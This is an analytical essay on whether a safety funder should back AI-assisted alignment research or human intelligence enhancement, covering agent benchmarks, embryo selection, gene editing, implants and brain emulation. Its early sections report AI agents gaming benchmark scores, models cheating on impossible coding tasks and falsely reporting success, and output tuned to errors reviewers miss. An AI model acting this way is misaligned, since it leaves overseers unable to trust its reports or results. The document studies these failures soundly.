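The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), according to a monitor that read their work afterwards. Mostly they resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues reported no methods that came from cheating, but they warn that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

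In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours writing training data to help align an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The resulting model scored 65% on an audit of the ten problems, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

People still had to decide which kinds of misbehaviour to study and find benchmarks that measured them properly. When the agents worked towards only one benchmark, their methods didn't carry over to others. If a problem is new or very rare, there may be no benchmark for the agents to work towards.

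*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes a study in which agents did this missing step, creating benchmarks. People still played a pivotal role, particularly in coming up with ideas. So human guidance added nothing measurable once somebody had chosen the target, but mattered a lot in choosing it. The agents were also poor at pinpointing where an AI had gamed its score, which a safety team needs to know before it trusts a good result.

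Running more agents doesn't solve this, because their ideas tend to be similar. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, 98% of the agents' methods for keeping a model from agreeing with users' false beliefs used the same basic technique. Five human judges can match one extraordinary judge only if their mistakes are independent, and the mistakes of five copies of one model are much less independent than those of five people.

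### Why AI helps most where answers can be checked

The pattern comes partly from how companies train AI. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers, and the training strengthens whatever produced the ones that scored well. A computer can score a program or a formal proof with little computation, so it can do this millions of times. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) already reported the most striking gains in fields where answers are easy to verify. Nobody can automatically score an argument that a future superintelligence will be safe, so training has to rely on whether people approve of the argument, which rewards arguments that merely look right.

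The usefulness of a finished tool also depends on how easily its results can be checked. If an agent succeeds at 46% of tasks and its failures are independent, three attempts will include a success 84% of the time (1 − 0.54³). If a test can identify the success, the researcher gets a working result without reading the failures. Otherwise the researcher must read three plausible reports, of which one or two are probably wrong.

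Whether a single attempt by an AI agent is worthwhile depends on how long the result takes to check. At a 46% success rate, delegating a three-hour task saves an average of 0.46 × 3 ≈ 1.4 hours before checking. A researcher who needs two hours to check the result would, on average, save time by doing the task alone.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls tasks with clear criteria for success "crisp" and those without them "fuzzy". Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as whether a photograph contains a bus. The worst are those where human judgement is systematically wrong. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that a substance called the ether carried light, until experiments and Einstein's theory led them to abandon the idea. Safety research has many tasks of this kind, because nobody can release a dangerous AI to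 see what it does. Capabilities research has fewer, which is one reason AI tools may help it more than safety research.

| Safety work | How people can find out whether it is right |
|---|---|
| Writing code for an experiment | Run it and see whether it reproduces known results |
| Reducing misbehaviour that benchmarks measure | Use tests the AI has not seen |
| Proving a theorem about how agents behave | Run a proof checker |
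| Deciding whether the theorem's assumptions fit real AI systems | Experts argue, and may all be wrong |
| Choosing which kinds of misbehaviour to measure | Wait for one that everybody missed |
| Judging whether a method will work on a much smarter AI | No safe test exists |

Correct results can still lead to a wrong decision. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give some evidence that the next AI is not secretly pursuing its own aims. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk starts at 50% and each paper halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the risk falls to about 0.1%. But if all ten depend on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers are worthless, the risk is about 5%, or 50 times as high.

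### Whether to hand alignment over to AI

Many people at AI companies hope that AI will eventually do most of the alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI able to solve the problem would already be dangerous, and that nobody could check its proposals, however persuasive they were. They also argue that people can't train an AI to be good only at alignment, because they have no correct answers to train it on.

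They accept that weaker AI could help people understand what happens inside a network. But they don't think this understanding amounts to a plan for alignment, just as knowing what is inside an atom isn't enough to build a nuclear reactor that won't melt down.

The usual reply is that the handover can be gradual. Researchers first make sure that today's AI isn't working against them, then use it to help align a slightly more capable one, which helps with the next, so no AI in the chain has to solve the whole problem at once. OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher that can advance both AI and alignment by March 2028. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people at OpenAI still set priorities and assess results, and that the company says it doesn't know how to let AI fully improve itself safely.

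The experiment with Sonnet and Opus is a small example of such a step. A less capable model did useful alignment work on a more capable one, so an AI doesn't have to be dangerously brilliant to contribute. But the less capable model worked on ten known problems, with a measure that people had chosen. Yudkowsky and Soares are talking about a problem that the best researchers have failed to solve, and nobody has shown that many small steps would solve it.

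Other critics think Yudkowsky and Soares have the wrong kind of AI in mind. They argue that an AI could be very good at predicting which training methods will work while having hardly any goals, and that people could use its predictions to choose between methods. They also compare alignment to building an army that won't stage a coup, a problem that involves no deep mystery and allows plenty of partial tests. The hard part is knowing whether soldiers who obey in peacetime will obey in a crisis. This may well be a better comparison than alchemy, but people would still have much the same difficulty in checking.

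Some researchers hope to make checking easier by breaking a large question into small ones. In one version, two AIs debate a claim until a person has to judge only the one point it depends on. Bowkis and colleagues think such methods could help but see two obstacles. Some of the small questions will still be matters of judgement, and no existing method is good at combining the answers when they share assumptions, as the ten papers did.

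They also argue that gradual handover can fail even if no AI tries to deceive anyone. AI trained to please reviewers will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers miss. It will also make some mistakes that a person would never think to look for, such as naming a test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the AI being tested. In most sciences, later experiments expose errors like these, but here the correction could come after the release of a dangerous system. If each handover had a 5% chance of an unnoticed error, a chain of ten would have about a 40% chance of at least one (1 − 0.95^10).

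The claim that useful AI must be dangerous is therefore weaker than the claim that people can't check its work. The replies so far don't answer the second claim, and Bowkis and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from milder assumptions. But the difficulty of checking work also counts against relying on human proposals. Enhanced researchers would have to know when they were right, and everyone else would have to decide whether to believe them. Yudkowsky and Soares, however, expect smarter humans to be easier to trust than AI.

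### What another dollar buys

A safety team can use agents for experiments without handing alignment over to them. But the funder can't afford OpenAI's level of use. The median researcher there used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, which would come to about $550,000 a year over 230 working days. The $400,000 a year the funder might divert would give each of 18 researchers about $97 per working day.

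That is still plenty for some kinds of work. A 48-hour search like those run by Chen and colleagues costs about $1,000 in AI usage and perhaps another $1,000 in rented chips, so $400,000 would pay for about 200 searches. A team of 18 would run out of problems with good benchmarks long before it ran out of money. The first few searches could be excellent value, but later ones would need benchmarks that don't exist yet.

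The value of buying more computing power depends on how much the team already has. Suppose that the pace of research grows with the square root of staff multiplied by computing power. If the team now spends $400,000 a year on computing power, diverting the money for two posts, a tenth of the staff, doubles that budget and makes research √(0.9 × 2) ≈ 1.34 times as fast. If the team already spends $4 million, the same money adds only a tenth, and research slows slightly, to √(0.9 × 1.1) ≈ 0.995 times its old pace. The square root is only an assumption, but OpenAI's staff valued 30% of their computing power about as highly as 40% of their team, so they seem to find computing power scarcer than colleagues.

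There is less evidence that training helps. People with more experience of AI tools reported larger gains in METR's survey, but enthusiasts may both use AI more and overrate it. But two days of training take less than 1% of a working year, so even a small benefit would make up for the time. The most useful skill to teach is probably how to catch an agent that hasn't done what it claims. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible coding tasks in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of cases. Both models are now out of date, but writing the test before giving an agent the task is a good habit with any model.

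The team should be wary of building its own general-purpose agents. OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, so the next commercial release may well do the same job for the price of a subscription. Tests that the agents never see and benchmarks for neglected kinds of misbehaviour will probably keep their value longer, because better agents make them more useful.

A trial can show whether a larger AI allowance is worth the money. For each suitable task, the team tosses a coin to choose the ordinary allowance or the larger one. It records the hours people spend, including checking time, and someone who doesn't know which allowance applied counts the errors. Researchers list their tasks in advance and must include any they would hate to do with the smaller allowance, because leaving those out spoiled METR's second trial.

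More output is worth much less if the threshold view is right. In the earlier invented example, if agents produced ten times as many proposals of the same quality, the researcher would still be wrong about 96% of the proposals they accepted. A funder who finds this problem in the team should fund checking before funding more proposals. The $400,000 would pay two outside researchers from a different school of thought to look for flaws in the team's favourite ideas.

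## Gene editing, embryo selection and brain implants

Several biological methods might create the extra ability needed on the threshold view, but most work only on people who haven't been born yet.

| Method | Possible gain | State in late 2026 | Main obstacle | First extra research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among IVF embryos | 5 to 7 IQ points from ten embryos | On sale | Few embryos, imprecise scores | Late 2040s |
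| Repeated selection, or selection of single chromosomes | 25 to 50 points or more, in theory | Partly done in mice | Making healthy eggs and sperm from laboratory cells | Around 2050 |
| Editing many genes before birth | Unknown, perhaps very large | Not yet possible | Finding the right variants and changing hundreds of them safely | 2050s to 2070s |
| Editing genes in an adult's brain | 30 to 45 points at most | A proposal | Reaching the brain's cells, which have finished developing | Unknown |
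| Brain implants | None shown | Restore lost abilities in patients | No design that would raise general intelligence | Unknown |
| Brain emulation | Unknown | Wiring diagram of a fruit fly's brain | Nobody understands neurons well enough | Unknown |

### What choosing an embryo adds

In IVF (in vitro fertilisation), doctors fertilise several eggs in a laboratory and let the embryos grow for a few days. A technician takes a few cells from each embryo and reads their DNA, and a company works out a polygenic score for each embryo. The parents then have the embryo with the highest score placed in the womb. Nobody changes any DNA, so the parents could have had the same child without selection, but selection makes a child with a high score more likely.

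The expected gain over an average embryo is

(expected best of *n* draws) × (SD of the score among siblings)

The first factor comes from the bell curve. The largest of five numbers drawn from it averages 1.16 SDs above the mean. The largest of ten averages 1.54, the largest of 100 averages 2.51, and the largest of 1,000 averages only 3.24.

The second factor depends on how much the score can predict. A score that explains a share *r*² of the variance in IQ has an SD of 15 × √*r*² points in the whole population. Siblings inherit their genes from the same two parents, so only about half of that variance remains among them, and the SD falls to 15 × √(*r*²/2). For ten embryos and a score that explains 10% of the variance, the gain is

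1.54 × 15 × √(0.10/2) ≈ 5 IQ points

| Share of IQ variance the score explains | Best of 5 embryos | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3% | 2.6 points | 3.4 | 5.5 |
| 10% | 3.9 | 5.2 | 8.4 |
| 14% | 4.6 | 6.1 | 10.0 |
| 19% | 5.4 | 7.1 | 11.6 |
| 33% | 7.1 | 9.4 | 15.3 |
| 50% | 8.7 | 11.5 | 18.8 |

In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), Karavani, Zuk and colleagues tested this kind of model by combining the DNA of real people into simulated embryos. Their score explained 4.3% of the variance in IQ. Choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos gained about 3 IQ points, and choosing from five, a typical number for one IVF cycle, gained about 2.5.

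Earlier estimates were higher because they assumed better polygenic scores. Shulman and Bostrom's *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014) estimates that selecting the best of ten embryos would add about 11.5 IQ points, which requires a score that explains half the variance in IQ. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis with figures from 2016 and 2017, estimates that common genetic variants could explain about a third of the variance, which would limit the gain to 9 points.

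These figures are averages, and individual children vary widely around them. Karavani and colleagues worked through a case in which the score explains 15% of the variance, the parents have average IQs, and the score and the parents' IQs together capture every genetic influence. The chosen child's expected IQ is 106, but the 95% range runs from 88 to 125, and about one in four such children would have an IQ below 100.

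Real IVF also produces smaller gains than the formula predicts. Many embryos never lead to a birth, in which case parents have to use their second or third choice. If each transfer had a 50% chance of success, the average gain in the table's 19% row would fall from 7 points to about 5. Parents who also select against disease would gain even less, since giving equal weight to two unrelated traits leaves about 71% of the gain on each. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper* adds that the number of viable embryos falls with the mother's age, and that selecting for IQ might raise the risk of anorexia and autism because some of the same variants are involved.

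### Telling siblings apart

A genetic score that looks accurate in the general population can still rank siblings poorly, because some of its accuracy comes from differences in ancestry and home environment, which siblings share. UC Davis reports that the latest score for years of education explains about 15% of the variance among unrelated white Americans but only about 5% among siblings. It explains almost none among people of colour, because most of the people in the underlying studies had European ancestry.

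Parents choosing an embryo therefore need the figure for siblings. In September 2026, the New York start-up Nucleus Genomics announced its newest intelligence score with a claim of 14 IQ points. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) explains that this is the expected gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. Compared with taking an average embryo, choosing the highest-scoring one gains half of that, about 7 points, or about 5 points with five embryos. The company says its score explains about 19% of the variance in underlying ability among siblings, and the formula gives the same 7 and 5 points from that figure.

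The company's 19% is compatible with a proposed ceiling of 14%, because the two figures measure different things. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a critical essay by a geneticist, used a large study of siblings to argue that no score built from the usual genetic markers could explain more than 14% of the variance in test results, which would limit the gain from choosing among ten embryos to 6 points. The company's 19% refers instead to the ability behind the results, and includes a correction for luck on the day, which adds variance that no gene could predict. Nucleus used a test that takes a few minutes, and the results of people who take it twice correlate at only about 0.6. Without the correction, the 19% falls to between 11 and 12% (0.19 × 0.6), which is below the ceiling.

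The correction is fair, since parents presumably care about a child's ability and not about luck on a test. But it assumes that a short test of verbal and numerical reasoning measures general intelligence. With the correction, the two sides' estimates of the average gain differ by only about a point, and they disagree mainly about whether the gain matters. The essay compares a gain of 6 points with the 8 points by which a person's score typically changes when they retake an IQ test a month later. That comparison is a little unfair, because the change on a retest is noise that averages out, while a genetic gain would be permanent.

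A week before the launch, the National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry's watchdog, recommended that Nucleus stop implying it could identify which embryo would be the smartest. The company said it would appeal. A score could produce an average gain of 7 points and still usually miss the best embryo. Karavani and colleagues studied 28 large families with grown-up children, using a genetic score that explained about a quarter of the variance in height. The child with the top score was the tallest in only about a quarter of the families. A score for IQ, which explains less of the variance, should do no better.

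Some findings also suggest that geneticists don't fully understand what these scores measure. In British data, the effects of variants on a child's own IQ were negatively correlated (−0.59) with the effects the same variants seemed to have through the parents. According to the critical essay, hidden biases in the data are a more likely explanation than genes that truly work in opposite directions. Either way, part of a score could come from something that choosing an embryo doesn't change.

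In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine called this kind of screening unproven and said clinics shouldn't use it yet. According to Live Science (2026), there is no agreed standard for how accurate a score must be before parents may use it to choose an embryo, and companies face few requirements to disclose which studies they rely on. Scientists are also divided, according to *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026). Independent tests on siblings whose data the companies never used would settle most of the dispute about accuracy.

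Price matters more to a funder than accuracy does. In CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*, a patient said that screening her embryos with Nucleus had cost about $10,000. A gain of 7 IQ points is close to half an SD, so if parents were chosen at random, it would take nearly 6,000 selected children to produce one more person with an IQ of 160 or above. The screening alone would cost nearly $60 million. Far fewer children would be needed if the parents were very able. Even so, the $400,000 a year that the funder might divert would pay for only 40 screenings a year, and none of the children would start research before the late 2040s.

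### Selecting more than once

Producing more embryos doesn't help much. With a score as good as Nucleus reports, a couple would need about 1,000 embryos to gain one standard deviation, and with weaker scores, tens of thousands. Eggs grown from stem cells might someday make 100 embryos affordable, but the best of 100 would still be less than 12 points above average.

Repeated selection gets round this limit by breeding from the embryos chosen in each round. *Iterated embryo selection*, an entry in an effective altruism wiki, credits Carl Shulman with describing it in 2009.

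1. Scientists score embryos from several couples and keep the best.
2. They take stem cells from those embryos and grow them into eggs and sperm.
3. They combine these to make new embryos, which begin from a higher average.
4. They repeat the process as often as they like, and then place the best embryo in a womb.

A human generation usually takes 25 years or more, but here it might take months. If each round gained 7 points, six rounds would gain 42, which counts as strong enhancement, but later rounds would add somewhat less because selected embryos resemble each other more. The scores would also grow less accurate, since most of them use markers near the important variants, and each round of reproduction separates some markers from their variants.

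Breeding repeatedly from one couple's embryos would amount to severe inbreeding, so the method requires several couples. With eight founders, each contributes about an eighth of the child's genes, which many parents would probably refuse.

Other designs avoid the problem by choosing among chromosomes. People have two copies of each chromosome, one from each parent, and pass on a mixture of the two. Suppose a laboratory could pick the better of each parent's two copies of all 22 ordinary chromosomes and, for simplicity, that all of them matter equally. The expected gain is √44 × 0.564, or 3.7 SDs of the score. With the 19% score, one SD of the score is 6.5 IQ points, so a child from a single couple would gain about 24 points. That is more than three times the gain from choosing the best of ten embryos, because each chromosome is chosen separately instead of as part of a whole embryo.

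Iterated meiotic selection could produce larger gains by repeating meiosis in a dish and keeping the best cells each time. Meiosis is the cell division that shuffles a person's chromosomes and halves their number when the body makes eggs or sperm. The *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* estimates that, if someone developed the necessary technique, it could raise a cell's score by more than 10 SDs in a few months for very roughly $100,000. Benson-Tilsen converts this into IQ by noting that a score which explains 12% of the variance has a correlation with IQ of about one third. Raising the score by 10 SDs would therefore raise IQ by 3.3 SDs, or about 50 points.

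Benson-Tilsen's goal of seven SDs is much further off. Even with the accuracy Nucleus reports, it would take a shift of about 16 SDs in the score (7 / 0.44), far beyond anyone whose DNA geneticists have studied, so they can't know whether the effects of thousands of variants would still add up at that level. Animal breeding suggests they might. Chickens bred for meat in 2005 weighed more than four times as much at eight weeks as a breed from 1957 raised on the same feed. But fast-growing chickens suffer more from bad legs and weak hearts, and a breeder, unlike a parent, can discard a line that turns out badly.

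One objection to enhancement, which the *Overview* calls Algernon's law, is that if a simple change made brains better at no cost, evolution would probably have made it already. There are ways around this. Variants with tiny harmful effects persist because natural selection is too weak to remove them all, but a laboratory can select much more strongly. Some changes also had drawbacks that hardly matter now, such as making the brain burn more calories.

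### Making a healthy egg

Every strong version of selection depends on turning an ordinary laboratory cell into an egg, a sperm or an embryo that develops normally. Benson-Tilsen's *Methods for strong human germline engineering* treats this as a central problem. Cells carry chemical marks on their DNA that control which genes are active. An egg needs a particular set of marks, which differs from a skin cell's and partly from a sperm's. If the marks are wrong, the embryo may die or the child may be born with a serious disorder, even if the DNA sequence is perfect.

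Biologists have produced healthy mice from eggs grown from stem cells, but doing the same in humans is harder. In September 2025 a team at Oregon Health & Science University made 82 egg-like cells by moving the nuclei of skin cells into donated eggs. After fertilisation, about 9% grew into embryos of the age that clinics use, and all of those had the wrong chromosomes. The wiki entry cites a median forecast of 2033 for the first human birth from stem-cell eggs or sperm.

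A first birth would not show that repeated selection is safe. Couples who can't have children otherwise might accept some risk for one round. With six rounds, the marks could go wrong in any of them, and parents who could conceive normally have much less reason to take that risk.

### Editing many genes at once

Gene editing changes DNA, usually with CRISPR, a molecular tool that finds a chosen sequence and cuts or alters it. Editing could in principle introduce any variant, whereas embryo selection is limited to variants the parents carry.

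In *Heritable polygenic editing*, Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues (2025) calculated how this might affect disease. They assumed that the variants large studies link to each condition cause it, and modelled changing the ten most important ones in an average genome. The lifetime risk of Alzheimer's disease fell from 5% to under 0.6%, type 2 diabetes from 10% to 0.2%, and coronary artery disease from 6% to 0.1%. The risk of depression fell much less, from 15% to 9%. Five edits lowered "bad" cholesterol by about five standard deviations.

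Those results don't transfer to intelligence, which Visscher and colleagues did not model. Cholesterol responds so strongly because a few rare variants have large effects. Most variants that affect a complex trait shift it by less than about 1% of a standard deviation, or 0.15 points for IQ. At that rate, a gain of 38 points would take more than 250 edits. It would take more than 500 if half the chosen variants had no effect themselves and were only located near the ones that do.

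Nobody can do this yet, and Visscher and colleagues are frank about why.

- Geneticists know very few of the variants that cause common diseases with certainty. Most studies find the right neighbourhood on a chromosome, not the variant itself.
- Editing tools sometimes alter the wrong place, and hundreds of edits multiply the chances.
- One variant can affect several traits, so a change that protects against one disease may raise the risk of another. New combinations of many variants could make an embryo unable to survive.
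- An edit may work differently in another environment, or in people whose other genes differ.

Visscher and colleagues think that editing tens or hundreds of variants might become technically possible in about 30 years. Shai Carmi, who worked on the 2019 study, replied in *Nature* with Henry Greely and Kevin Mitchell that editing embryos against disease is unsafe and unproven, and that the predictions were too optimistic. Visscher and colleagues also call the technique speculative, so the disagreement is smaller than it sounds. Their estimates are upper bounds that depend on every assumption being correct.

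*How to Make Superbabies*, a 2025 essay by Denecke and Korpan, two advocates of enhancement, argues for reducing the danger by editing in rounds. Scientists would change a few variants in a dish of stem cells, read the DNA of the surviving cells, discard any with errors, and repeat the process with the rest. This method works well against misplaced edits, which scientists can detect in the lab, but does nothing about wrongly chosen variants. Scientists would also still have to turn a heavily edited stem cell into a healthy embryo.

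### What the technique would cost, and when researchers would arrive

Benson-Tilsen guesses that a strong form of reprogenetics would take $200 million to $1 billion and 5 to 10 years to develop. The children would then need 15 to 20 years to grow up. If work on that scale began now, the first of them could start research between the late 2040s and the late 2050s. Visscher and colleagues estimate 30 years for editing, which would move the date to the 2070s.

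These are guesses about research that may stall, and the shorter one comes from an enthusiast. Few medical techniques this complex have gone from missing their central step to routine use within a decade. The money also has to be raised first. The funder's $400,000 a year comes to $4 million over ten years, or between 0.4% and 2% of the total. It could support a laboratory working on one obstacle, such as the chemical marks, but it would save time only if others paid for the rest.

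Caution could add several more years. A responsible clinic would want to watch the first few children grow before it helped thousands of parents, and some effects on the mind show up only in adolescence. If the clinic waited five years between the first births and wider use, a handful of enhanced researchers might start work around 2050, and the larger number Benson-Tilsen hopes for would follow in 2055 or later. Whether that is soon enough depends on the deadline and on the chance of a halt.

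### The law on embryos

Choosing embryos by intelligence is legal in the United States, where no federal law covers it. Progress Educational Trust's *Genetic screening of embryos may not lead to smarter babies* reported in 2019 that British law allowed screening only to prevent serious inherited disease, and many other countries have a similar limit.

Heritable editing, which makes changes that a child would pass on, faces much stricter rules. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited to try to make them immune to HIV. He had broken national regulations and basic research ethics, and he went to prison. China has since made it a crime to implant an edited embryo. A 2020 survey by Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited starting a pregnancy with a genetically modified embryo,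 and none explicitly permitted it.

Since the end of 2015, the US Congress has attached a clause to the Food and Drug Administration's annual budget that forbids the agency to consider any application for a trial of heritable editing. A trial is illegal without the agency's approval, so the clause works as a ban, although the United States has no outright one. Congress has to renew the clause each year, and if it didn't, the agency could consider applications again.

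Calls for a moratorium go beyond existing law. In 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists, some of whom had helped to invent CRISPR, asked all countries to forbid heritable editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years. In May 2025, three international bodies for cell and gene therapy asked for ten years. A ten-year moratorium from 2025 would end around the time Benson-Tilsen thinks the technique might be ready, so it might not delay the first births much if laboratory research continued, but it might delay them a great deal if investors and scientists left the field.

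Several American start-ups began work on embryo editing in 2025, and one of them, Preventive, raised about $30 million. The companies say they aim to prevent disease. The same tools could be used to increase intelligence once researchers knew which genetic variants to change. This is partly why advocates of enhancement support the work, and why some opponents doubt that editing could be limited to preventing disease.

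Visscher and colleagues cite a survey in which 64% of respondents in India favoured heritable editing for intelligence, far more than in any other country surveyed. They suggest that governments might permit it for fear of falling behind a rival that does. The first enhanced researchers may then grow up in a country where the funder has no staff.

Repeated embryo selection does not directly change any DNA sequence, so a ban on editing might not cover it. Regulators would still have to approve the use of eggs and sperm made from laboratory cells, which Britain does not allow in treatment.

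### Editing the brain of an adult

None of the methods described so far would make the present team more able. In a 2023 analysis that If Anyone Builds It lists among its resources, Denecke and Korpan argued that adults might become significantly more intelligent by using CRISPR on their own brains. Scientists would choose several hundred genetic variants from the same studies that produce polygenic scores, pack the editing molecules into tiny fat bubbles or emptied viruses, and send these into the brain to change the DNA of its neurons.

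Such a method would have great advantages. The patients could consent, and they could return to work within months instead of starting school.

Getting the editing tools into the brain is the most obvious difficulty. The walls of the brain's blood vessels keep out most large particles, and the liver absorbs most of the fat bubbles that doctors inject into the blood. Viruses get further, but the immune system learns to recognise them, so a second dose may fail, and hundreds of edits would probably need many doses. The first approved CRISPR therapy, for sickle cell disease, avoids these problems because doctors take blood-forming cells out of the patient, edit them, and put them back, which they can't do with a brain.

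Mistakes also matter more in editing an adult brain than in editing stem cells, because they occur across billions of neurons that the body rarely replaces and nobody can inspect. A laboratory editing stem cells can check the results and discard any bad cells.

A more serious doubt is whether the edits would do anything in an adult. Many of the variants linked to intelligence probably act while the brain is growing, by influencing how neurons multiply, move and connect. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 300 edits would add 45 IQ points if made in an embryo. If the same edits reached only half of an adult's neurons and had 30% of their effect there, the adult would gain about 7 points (45 × 0.5 × 0.3) from a dangerous procedure.

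The *Overview* puts an "optimistic ceiling" of 2 to 3 SDs (30 to 45 points) on the method, though this figure isn't based on any measurement. That range would span medium and strong enhancement, and it might be enough for the threshold view if the patients were already brilliant.

No trial has tested whether the plan raises intelligence in people. By 2025 the people who proposed it were arguing for editing embryos, and Denecke was running Bootstrap Bio, a start-up with that aim. Their change of direction is some evidence that embryo editing looked more promising to the people who had studied adult editing most closely. A funder who wants to revive the adult plan could pay for an experiment that compares edits made in adult mice with the same edits made at conception. The share of the effect that remains when the edits are made in adults would show whether the delivery problem is worth solving.

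Two more speculative proposals try to restore what the brain loses after childhood. One would treat adults with the signalling molecules that make young brains quick to learn, if such master signals exist. The other would transplant more than 100 million laboratory-grown neurons into the brain. Human tissue appears to connect itself when scientists graft it into mice. Either treatment might disturb an adult's existing knowledge and personality, and extra neurons won't help if the brain's long-distance wiring limits thought.

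### What implants can and can't do

Implants have helped people with paralysis and sight loss. By early 2026, about 20 people, most of them paralysed, had received a device from the company Neuralink that lets them move a computer cursor by thinking about it. A team at the University of California, Davis, used 256 electrodes to turn a paralysed man's attempts at speech into text with about 97% accuracy. In a European-led trial reported in 2025, a chip under the retina improved the sight of 26 of 32 patients who had lost their central vision.

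All these devices restore a connection between a working brain and the outside world. The paralysed man already knew what he wanted to say, and the implant bypassed the damage that kept him from saying it. A healthy researcher can already speak and type faster than they can have good ideas, so an implant that let them communicate faster would add little.

The nearest thing to enhancement is a memory implant. Robert Hampson and colleagues tested it in 2018 on a small group of epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains. The team recorded the brain activity that preceded correct answers and played similar patterns back, and memory scores rose by about 35%. Many of these patients already had poor memories, and nobody knows whether a healthy person would improve.

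Engineers lack both the hardware and a design for an implant that would raise general intelligence. No one knows how a computer connected to the brain should process signals from neurons to improve thinking. The *Overview* describes connecting brain tissue to other brain tissue as more promising, because neurons have some ability to organise themselves. About half of the human brain consists of long-distance wiring, compared with perhaps a tenth in rodents, which suggests that communication between distant areas matters a lot for intelligence. Metal or glass fibre could carry signals faster than nerves do, so an implant that linked several areas through a million or more extra connections might make a person cleverer.

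Adding connections through implants might also bring no benefit. Current electrodes kill more neurons than they record from, which rules out adding millions of them. They also send signals in only one direction, while natural connections adjust through feedback in both directions, and learning may depend on that. Reaching a million connections would take at least a hundred times as many as today's implants have.

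Linking two people's brains might take about a hundred times fewer connections, so somebody could try it sooner. It would let two researchers share half-formed thoughts they can't put into words. The *Overview* leaves open whether this would make either of them much better at philosophy, and the link wouldn't remove a blind spot they both have.

Brain emulation would replace the biological brain with software. Scientists would scan a brain in enough detail to run it as a program, which could then think faster, work in many copies and be improved through changes tested one at a time. In 2024 researchers completed the wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, while a human brain has about 86 billion. A wiring diagram is also not enough, because learning depends on changes inside neurons, over seconds and longer, that nobody understands. Benson-Tilsen considers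 this path more dangerous than the others. An emulation can grow larger than a skull would allow, so even a partial success could become a powerful AI. Engineers who filled the gaps in their knowledge with whatever seemed to work might also produce a mind that reasons like a person but has different goals.

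## Whether smarter people would speed up safety more than AI development

Once parents can buy stronger embryo selection, or doctors can prescribe a drug that makes people smarter, some of the people who benefit will build more powerful AI, which will leave less time to work out how to make it safe.

Suppose the deadline comes when capabilities researchers have done a fixed amount of work. Enhancement makes safety research 1 + *g* times as fast and capabilities research 1 + *k* times as fast. The time left then shrinks by a factor of 1 + *k*, while safety researchers get 1 + *g* times as much done in each remaining year. The total safety research done before the deadline changes by a factor of

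(1 + *g*) / (1 + *k*)

so enhancement helps only if *g* is larger than *k*. The table assumes a deadline ten years away and a method that works at once.

| Case | *g* | *k* | Years until the deadline | Safety research done, in years of work at today's pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enhancement | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Favourable | 30% | 10% | 9.1 | 11.8 |
| Unfavourable | 10% | 30% | 7.7 | 8.5 |
| Equal | 100% | 100% | 5 | 10 |

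A slow method changes less because it affects only the research left to do when it arrives. If the deadline is 2060 and the first enhanced researchers start in 2050, they affect only the last ten of 34 years. The total then rises by about 5% in the favourable case and falls by about 5% in the unfavourable case.

People can agree that superintelligence is dangerous and still disagree about whether smarter people would speed up safety more than AI development. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes holding back technologies that raise the risk of human extinction and speeding up those that lower it. Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, maps the arguments of Bostrom's book and finds this principle used both for and against slowing cognitive enhancement. Enhancement is one path to superintelligence, which is a reason to slow it down, but it would also help people work out how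 to control a superintelligence.

### Which research gains more from extra ability

Benson-Tilsen has argued both sides at length, and says that some of the arguments against enhancement in the second essay are false or misleading as they stand. One argument for enhancement, from *HIA and X-risk part 1*, is that doing harm takes less knowledge than doing good. Anyone with a knife can cut into a patient, but a surgeon has to know where to cut, what to do next and how to care for the patient afterwards. Making nuclear material melt down is easier than getting usable power from it. A safe superintelligence likewise needs more ideas than a dangerous one, and safety researchers can't rely on trial and error to find them.

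Smarter researchers would speed up safety more than capabilities (*g* would be larger than *k*) only if thinking takes up a larger share of safety work. That may be true, because much capabilities research waits for chips. Safety wouldn't gain more just because it needs more ideas. Even if it needs twice as many, people who find ideas twice as fast will halve the time for both kinds of research. Suppose everybody gets 30% more done, and the pace of capabilities research grows with the square root of staff work. Then *k* is 14% (√1.3 ≈ 1.14), while *g* is the full 30% for safety theorists, who need little computing power. A safety team whose experiments also wait for chips would gain only 14%.

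Some capabilities research, however, does not need many chips. *HIA and X-risk part 2* separates "Red" research, which tries existing, working ideas on a huge scale, from "Blue" research, which looks for new ideas. Red research is more likely to set off an intelligence explosion at any given time, but Blue research contributes more to one in the long run. Enhancement would speed up Blue research about as much as it would speed up safety theory.

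This is a problem for plans that rely on enhanced children. Without a halt, the children will reach working age before the deadline only if today's methods have stalled and companies need new ideas, which is probably when *k* is largest. A halt would help by holding back Red research, which inspectors can find, but people could still do Blue research on an ordinary computer.

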